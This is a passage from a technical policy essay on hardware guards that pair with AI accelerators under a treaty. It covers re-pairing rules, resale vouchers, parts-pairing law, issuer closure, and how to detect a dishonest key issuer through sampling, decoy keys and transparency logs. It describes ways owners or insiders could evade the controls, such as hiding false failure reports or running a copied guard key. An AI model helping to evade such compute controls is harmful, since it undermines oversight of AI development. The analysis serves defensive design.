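Intel is much less strict about removal. An owner can take out a processor without permission, and the remaining ones keep their keys. An owner can also do a factory reset, which deletes the stored keys and makes the server start again as a new platform. The server must register again before it can prove its identity to outsiders, but SGX works locally without registration. This suits Intel's customers, who can reuse old servers freely. With guards, the approver would need to know about every removal, and a reset accelerator would have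 to stay idle until it was approved again.

### Ownership vouchers

When a pair is sold, the devices need a way to recognize their new owner. Two standards use signed ownership vouchers for this. In one of them, BRSKI, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8995 in 2021, a new device asks to join its owner's network, and the owner's server requests a voucher from a service run by the device's manufacturer. The voucher names the device and the owner, and the device verifies it with a key installed at the factory.

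A buyer of a used device generally needs a new voucher from the manufacturer, which can refuse to issue one because the device was stolen or because it would rather sell a new device. RFC 8995 discusses this power over resale and the possibility that a manufacturer goes out of business and leaves owners unable to get vouchers.

Under FIDO Device Onboard, a standard from the FIDO Alliance industry group, the manufacturer has less control because it doesn't have to approve each sale. The factory creates a voucher, and each seller adds a signed entry containing the next owner's public key. On first use, the device checks the chain of signatures from the factory's key to the current owner, who proves possession of the matching private key. After installation, an owner can have the device issue credentials for a new voucher and then resell the device.

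For guarded accelerators, such a chain would let sales continue when the approver was offline. But it would prove only that each seller agreed to the sale. It wouldn't stop a sale to a buyer excluded by a treaty, and the chain could break if a seller lost its private key. A compromise would be to require both the seller and the approver to sign each entry. Sales would again depend on the approver's cooperation, but the approver could no longer transfer a device without the seller.

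### Parts pairing and the law

Apple's experience with the iPhone shows why owners might object to strict re-pairing. An iPhone identifies some of its parts by serial number. A phone repaired with a screen or battery from another iPhone might show warnings or turn off certain features until Apple's system had matched the part to the phone. Apple says this practice, known as parts pairing, protects security and discourages the trade in stolen parts. Independent repairers object that it lets Apple decide which working parts they can use.

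In March 2024 Oregon became the first American state to restrict parts pairing. For devices made from 2025 onward, its law forbids manufacturers from using pairing to stop a replacement part from working, reduce a device's performance or display misleading warnings about the part. Colorado and Washington later passed their own restrictions. In April 2024 Apple said it would allow repairs with used genuine parts on some iPhones and extend its theft lock to parts from stolen phones.

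Oregon's law applies to products that people generally use at home, so it shouldn't affect data-center accelerators. But a guard check stops a working accelerator from running with an unapproved replacement part, which the law forbids on a phone. A similar state law covering business equipment might make guards illegal unless it contained an exception. Apple's theft lock suggests a narrower rule, in which an approver accepts any genuine part unless someone has reported it stolen or revoked it. This rule would protect a repair market, but it wouldn't stop an owner from choosing a guard whose key a laboratory had secretly extracted.

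### Diversion against stranded hardware

A treaty authority would have good reason to make re-pairing difficult, because an owner could hide false failure reports among real ones. In the middle case, about 2,100 accelerators in a fleet of 100,000 would fail each year, and in most years chance alone would put the number between 2,000 and 2,200. An owner could add about 90 false reports a year without attracting attention, and more if nobody knew the true failure rate, which differs more than tenfold between the low and high cases.

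Strict rules make false reports harder to exploit. The approver could demand the old device, compare failure rates between owners and choose the replacement guard itself. *International Security Applications* recommends giving each customer a random collection of devices, so that an attacker who had compromised a batch couldn't count on buying it. Choosing replacement guards at random would have the same advantage. The approver could also refuse to renew licenses for a device that inspectors found in the wrong place.

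Each added check gives an owner another way to lose the use of a working accelerator. A smuggler might accept that risk, but an honest company would have to buy more spares. Strict approval also lowers resale prices, because a used accelerator is worth little if the buyer can't be sure of getting a pairing record. A chipmaker that controls approvals could withhold them to weaken the used market for its chips and sell more new ones. A government with the same control could keep used accelerators from a rival country, or from a domestic company it disliked, without passing an export rule.

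The best compromise is probably for the approver to be strict only when an accelerator and its guard are separated. If the two are moved or sold together, the approver can check the buyer against a published list and otherwise approve the sale automatically. If an owner wants a new guard for a working accelerator, the approver should demand the old guard and choose the new one. Most resales would then require little discretion, and the approver would apply the closest scrutiny to about 680 guard replacements a year. Owners could still divert complete pairs, but the accelerators would remain subject to their guards.

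### When the issuer closes or refuses service

After an issuer closed, existing pairs would keep running if they needed only a stored pairing record. But about 680 guards would fail each year, and each failure would leave a working accelerator unusable. After four years, the fleet would have lost about 2,700 accelerators this way, and owners couldn't have paired new accelerators to replace any that had failed. If the pairs also needed operating licenses, all 100,000 accelerators would have stopped by the time the last licenses ran out.

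Changing issuers is difficult unless the designers plan for it. Under Intel's rules, each SGX platform belongs to one registration service, and switching to another requires new platform keys. An accelerator could leave the factory with the public keys of both a main issuer and a successor. The successor would hold copies of the registry but approve pairings only after several parties had declared the main issuer closed. This adds another key that someone could steal, but it avoids recalling every accelerator if the main issuer closes.

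Refusal is harder to define than closure, since an issuer might call a refusal a security review. A ten-day deadline would help, after which an unanswered request could go to a second body. Automatic approval at the deadline would be dangerous, because an owner could block the issuer's server and wait. An issuer that refuses in writing should give a reason that the second body could check, such as a reported theft or a broken seal.

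An issuer that was closing for good could also sign a final release that let accelerators work without guards. Owners would keep the use of their expensive hardware, but the restrictions would end. Every accelerator would have to recognize the release from the start, and anyone who stole the release key could remove the restrictions from the whole fleet at once.

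## How a dishonest or compromised key issuer could be detected

A chipmaker, guard maker or governance authority that certifies devices could misuse its position in four main ways. It could certify guards that don't exist, letting an ordinary card pass as one. It could keep copies of the secrets it loads into chips. It could build altered chips, or let someone else alter them. It could also secretly sign approvals, such as one for a rule update that exempts a friendly government. Inspection under a microscope may reveal an altered chip, and counting the finished guards may reveal surplus certificates, but a copied key leaves no trace until someone uses it.

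### Controls in the factory

*International Security Applications* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), Part III of the flexHEG series, proposes controls on production, mainly of guards, run by an international body, the member states or both. The body could lock some of the factory's equipment so that it makes only the approved design unless a representative authorizes another. Observers, perhaps one from each major bloc, would watch the work alongside security cameras. Staff would undergo background checks for ties to intelligence agencies, and guards would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.

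Someone other than the manufacturer would then test every guard. Each guard would be assigned at random to a testing site and, as far as possible, to a customer.

Testers would examine about one in a thousand finished devices more closely. They would fuzz the guard, which means feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs, and tamper with it to see whether it disabled itself. Because detailed imaging is expensive, they might image only some of these devices.

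Aarne and Petrie propose publishing all these procedures and paying researchers who find flaws in them. They argue that secrecy would gain little because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the procedures anyway. They also want authorized teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to corrupt the production process. They expect that even an imperfect version of these controls would make the factory harder to attack than other parts of the system. The factory doesn't exist yet, so the authorized attacks would be the first real test of that expectation.

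A keyed accelerator would need similar controls, since a flaw in its pairing check would let it run outside the control of an uncompromised security processor. These controls would be harder to apply because an accelerator is a far larger chip, its design is secret, and customers want it quickly.

### What a sample can find

Suppose an attacker slips n altered devices into production, and inspectors pick each finished device with probability p. One altered device escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one is therefore:

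1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 altered devices and p = 0.001, the chance that at least one altered device enters the sample is about 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the same formula and result in a footnote, but they describe the formula as the chance that none does, which is about 37%.

| Altered devices | Chance of sampling at least one at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of imaging at least one if inspectors image a tenth of the sample |
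|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |

The last column applies to a flaw that affects nothing the other tests measure. Its figures assume that testers always recognize the flaw when they see it. If they imaged every sampled device but spotted the alteration only half the time, their chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices would fall from 63% to 39%.

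A higher sampling rate would help, but detailed imaging usually destroys the chip. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered devices, inspectors would have to sample about 3% of production, or 30,000 guards in every million. Even without more sampling, an attacker's risk accumulates over time, so adding 100 altered devices a year for ten years carries the same 63% risk of detection as adding 1,000 at once.

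The factory must not know in advance which devices the inspectors will take, or it could make sure that those were sound. To prevent this, the factory can first list its finished devices. Each inspecting party then publishes a hash of a secret random number, and the parties reveal their numbers only after all the hashes are public. The sum of the numbers determines the sample. No party can choose its number in response to the others, so the sample is random if at least one party is honest.

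If inspectors found one altered guard in a sample of 1,000 from a fleet of a million, the best estimate would be about 1,000 altered guards in the fleet, but any number from about 25 to 5,600 would be reasonably consistent with that result. The discovery also wouldn't show whether the designer, the factory or a later handler was responsible. Random assignment, which stops an attacker from buying a whole bad batch, would have scattered the remaining altered guards among all customers, so the authority would need good production records to trace the rest.

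A chipmaker could also put the same flaw in every chip. If the design is secret, inspectors can only compare chips with one another, so they would miss a flaw that all the chips share. If they knew what the circuit should look like, imaging a single chip might be enough to find the flaw. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest publishing the guard's design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest running some of the guard's logic on an FPGA, whose regular structure may make physical irregularities easier to spot.

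Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, mention an apparently accidental flaw in how AMD processors checked updates to their microcode, the low-level code that controls how they carry out instructions. The processors used an example key printed in an American government standard. Researchers at Google discovered this and were able to forge valid updates. Comparing AMD processors with one another would not have revealed the mistake.

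### Keys stolen from Gemalto's customers and RSA

Copying a private key doesn't change the chip that holds it, because the key is just a number. If a factory kept a copy of every security processor's key, inspectors could image all one million processors and find nothing wrong. Two well-known thefts of device secrets show how hard it is to find out later what someone copied.

Every SIM card contains a secret key, and the mobile operator needs a copy so that its network can recognize the card. Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM maker, loaded the keys into cards and sent copies to the operators in files. The Intercept (2015), citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the American and British intelligence agencies NSA and GCHQ had broken into Gemalto's network and intercepted keys on their way to operators. According to the documents, many SIM makers sent such files with weak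 encryption, and some occasionally used none. In one two-week trial in early 2010, GCHQ collected 85,000 keys by searching the email of just six addresses.

The public learned of this in February 2015, about five years later. Gemalto (2015) replied that it had noticed two sophisticated intrusions in June and July 2010 but couldn't identify the attackers then, and that it now thought the agencies were probably responsible. It denied that they could have stolen keys on a massive scale from its systems, since it had found intruders only on its office networks, where it didn't store keys. It also said it had never sold cards to the Somali operator from which the agencies had reportedly taken 300,000 keys. Windows Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* relays criticism from security researchers that the company was playing down the attack. Examining the cards could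 not settle the dispute, because a card is the same whether or not its key has leaked.

Gemalto announced no recall. It recommended encrypting keys in storage and in transit, using newer cards and giving each operator its own algorithm. The company said most of the cards at risk were prepaid and lasted only three to six months, so stolen keys would have been of limited use. A guard's key, however, might have to last for years. More encouragingly, GCHQ's automated collection failed against Pakistani networks, and Gemalto says it was using its secure transfer system with those networks at the time.

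The security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, each of which displays constantly changing login codes calculated from a secret seed. RSA kept a store of these seeds. In March 2011, it disclosed an intrusion but said it was confident that the stolen information did not enable a successful direct attack on SecurID customers, according to Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks*. On 2 June, it confirmed that attackers had used the information in an attempted attack on the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Schneier on Security's *The Story of the 2011 RSA Hack* (2021) says that the intruders obtained copies of seeds. A reader's comment there quotes RSA analyst Todd Leetham as saying that one server on the company's internet-connected network had a link to the seed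 store.

It is unclear how long the intruders had been inside RSA. *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* (Dissent, 2021) reproduces the opening of Andy Greenberg's account, in which Leetham almost catches up with them three or four days after he began tracking them. For more than two months, RSA's customers had an assurance that turned out to be wrong. Even in June, RSA maintained that the Lockheed attack did not reflect a new weakness in SecurID, according to IEEE Spectrum's *RSA Tries to Quell Customer Anger by Offering New Security Tokens*. An issuer that has lost its customers' secrets has reason to understate the loss, so guard owners shouldn't depend on the issuer to report it.

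To recover, RSA offered to replace tokens. eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* gives estimates of 40 million tokens in use and about $1.30 to replace each one, or $52 million in total. Guards would cost much more to replace, and each replacement would also need a new pairing record. eWeek also mentions plans to move some customers to a competitor that gave them more control over how their codes were generated.

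### Finding or preventing copies of a guard's key

Both thefts were possible because the secrets existed outside the devices. Observers could help confirm that a guard generates its own private key and keeps it on the chip. They could pick blank guards at random, run the provisioning steps on their own equipment and record everything that leaves each chip.

A dishonest design could hide part of the secret in a signature, where it would look like random data. It could also use a random number generator whose output the designers can predict, in which case nothing needs to leak. Observers would see only a normal certificate request in both cases.

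A cryptographic check could protect against a predictable generator. In the key-exchange example with the public numbers 5 and 23, a device picked the secret 6 and sent 8, the remainder of 5⁶ ÷ 23. Suppose a guard does the same at the factory, and an inspector then sends it a random number, 4. The guard must use 6 + 4 = 10 as its private key, so its public key must be 9, the remainder of 5¹⁰ ÷ 23. The inspector can calculate this 9 from the guard's first message, as the remainder of 8 × 5⁴ ÷ 23, without learning the 6.

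A designer who could predict the 6 would now also need the inspector's 4. The inspector would have to send the 4 over a connection that the factory couldn't read, then delete it. Inspectors from two rival states could each add a number. No published guard design includes this check, and it may not be easy to adapt to quantum-resistant signatures.

The approver may be able to detect a copied key once it is in use. It could give each guard a new random value whenever it renewed an operating license and ask for that value at the next renewal. If the real guard and a copy both requested renewals, one of them would soon return an outdated value. The approver would then know that two guards were using the same key, but not which was genuine. An owner could avoid detection by switching off the real guard and using only the copy, which would then return the expected value at each renewal.

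Inspectors might also use decoys by having the factory provision 100 extra security processors and then locking them away. Any later signature with one of their keys would prove that someone had copied the key. If a thief used 1,000 keys picked at random from a million that included the decoys' keys, the chance of using at least one decoy key would be about 9.5%. An insider who knew which processors were decoys would avoid their keys, so the inspectors should choose the decoys secretly after provisioning.

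### Public logs of certificates

A false certificate is easier to expose than a copied key because its holder has to show it to another device. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of website certificates, created false certificates for Google and other sites. One was discovered only after someone had used it to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that now covers most of the web. An issuer submits each new certificate to several logs and gets signed receipts. Major browsers reject certificates without enough receipts. Site owners can search the logs for certificates in their name that they never requested.

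The logs are append-only, so nobody can remove or change an entry without detection. Suppose a log has four certificates. Its operator hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. The operator then hashes those two results together to get a single value, called the root, and signs it. To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of certificate 4 and the combined hash of certificates 1 and 2. Anyone can then recalculate the root and compare it with the signed one. For a million certificates, the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Another short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

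An accelerator could require such a proof before accepting a guard's certificate. The issuer would then have to publish every certificate it wanted to use, and outsiders could look for two keys registered to one guard, or one key registered to several guards. The parallel tables of public keys could serve the same purpose if each keeper published its table in this form.

The PKfail findings show how long a visible error can last when nobody looks for it. Secure Boot on personal computers depends on a platform key, which controls the list of approved signers. Binarly's *PKfail* reported in 2024 that hundreds of products used test keys made by American Megatrends International (AMI), a firmware company. AMI had apparently expected manufacturers to replace the keys, and the certificates contained warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST". Someone had published one of the private keys on GitHub, in a file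 protected by a four-character password. An attacker with that key could make Secure Boot accept malicious code.

Affected firmware dated from May 2012 to June 2024, so the error persisted for 12 years. The leaked key was public for a shorter time. TechSpot's *PKfail security flaw far more extensive than initially* dates the leak to 2022, while Matrosov and Pagani date it to 2023. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* explains that the firmware checked keys only against a local list and that no automatic safeguard kept the test keys out of finished products. According to figures in Pagani's *PKfail Two Months Later* (2024), 791 of the first 10,095 firmware images uploaded to Binarly's free scanning service (7.8%) contained an untrusted key.

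Binarly noticed the problem because the platform key on some devices contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". It then scanned its collection of firmware and confirmed that products from unrelated companies had the same key. With a public log, anyone could have searched for the warning or the shared key as early as 2012.

Recovery required manufacturers to issue new firmware and owners to install it. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices released that year. They contrast this with Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks a computer's firmware against a hash in its fuses. A ransomware group published four Boot Guard private keys that it had stolen from the computer maker MSI in 2023, affecting 116 devices. Because the fused hash is hard to change, firmware that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys was still appearing in 2025. A guard or accelerator with an issuer's key in its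 fuses would have the same problem.

A log also can't show whether a certificate belongs to a real guard. A website's owner will object to a false certificate in its name, but nobody owns a guard that doesn't exist, so someone has to compare the log with a count of finished guards. Suppose observers count 1,000,000 guards leaving the factory and the log contains 1,000,050 certificates. The issuer might say that 50 guards broke after it certified them, so the observers should ask to see the broken ones. If they instead visited a random one in a thousand of the logged guards, they would have only a 4.9% chance of checking any of the 50 false entries.

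A complete log would also reveal commercial secrets. Competitors could see how many guards a company made each month and when it started producing a new model. If the log included pairings, they could estimate the size of each customer's data centers and how often its hardware failed. Armed forces would probably refuse to appear in it.

The operator could instead publish a hash of each entry, mixed with a random number so that nobody could guess the contents, and show the entries only to inspectors. Outsiders could no longer search for duplicate keys, but they could still count entries. Adding dummy entries would hide the count but would also let a dishonest issuer hide false certificates among them. A reasonable compromise is probably to publish the guards' public keys and total numbers after a delay, and to keep owners and locations confidential.

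### Secret approvals

An authority can misuse its power without creating a false device. Suppose five of its seven members sign a rule update that exempts one member's data center from a training limit, and they send the update only to that data center. All five signatures are genuine, and the other two members don't know the update exists.

The guards could reject any update, pairing or license policy that isn't in a public log. But if the five members controlled the log, they could add the exemption to a second version and show it only to the exempt data center. To expose this, each guard could include in its attestation reports the signed log root it relied on. Two different signed roots for a log of the same length would prove that the log's operator had lied, and anyone could check the proof.

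The guards could also require six of the seven members to co-sign each root, confirming only that they had seen the log entries, not that they agreed with them. Any five members would then have to show the log to at least one of the other two. One absent member couldn't block new approvals, but any two members could by refusing to sign.

An issuer can also do harm by omission, for example by failing to revoke a stolen key. Comparing published lists can reveal such omissions. Matrosov and Pagani found that the list of forbidden startup software from the UEFI Forum, an industry group, lacked entries that were on Microsoft's list. Manufacturers that relied on the Forum's list remained exposed to a publicly known attack for more than six months.

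Logs are least useful for an undeclared data center, because its guards would not send reports to inspectors. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for such sites by examining satellite images of unexplained buildings, watching rival countries' AI researchers and spying on other agencies. This would help, but the Gemalto case suggests that the agencies would have a conflict of interest. If an agency discovered that somebody had copied its rivals' guard keys, it might try to get its own copy and say nothing. The public learned of the SIM key operation from a whistleblower, so legal protection for people who report misuse of a signing key may be as valuable as another technical check.
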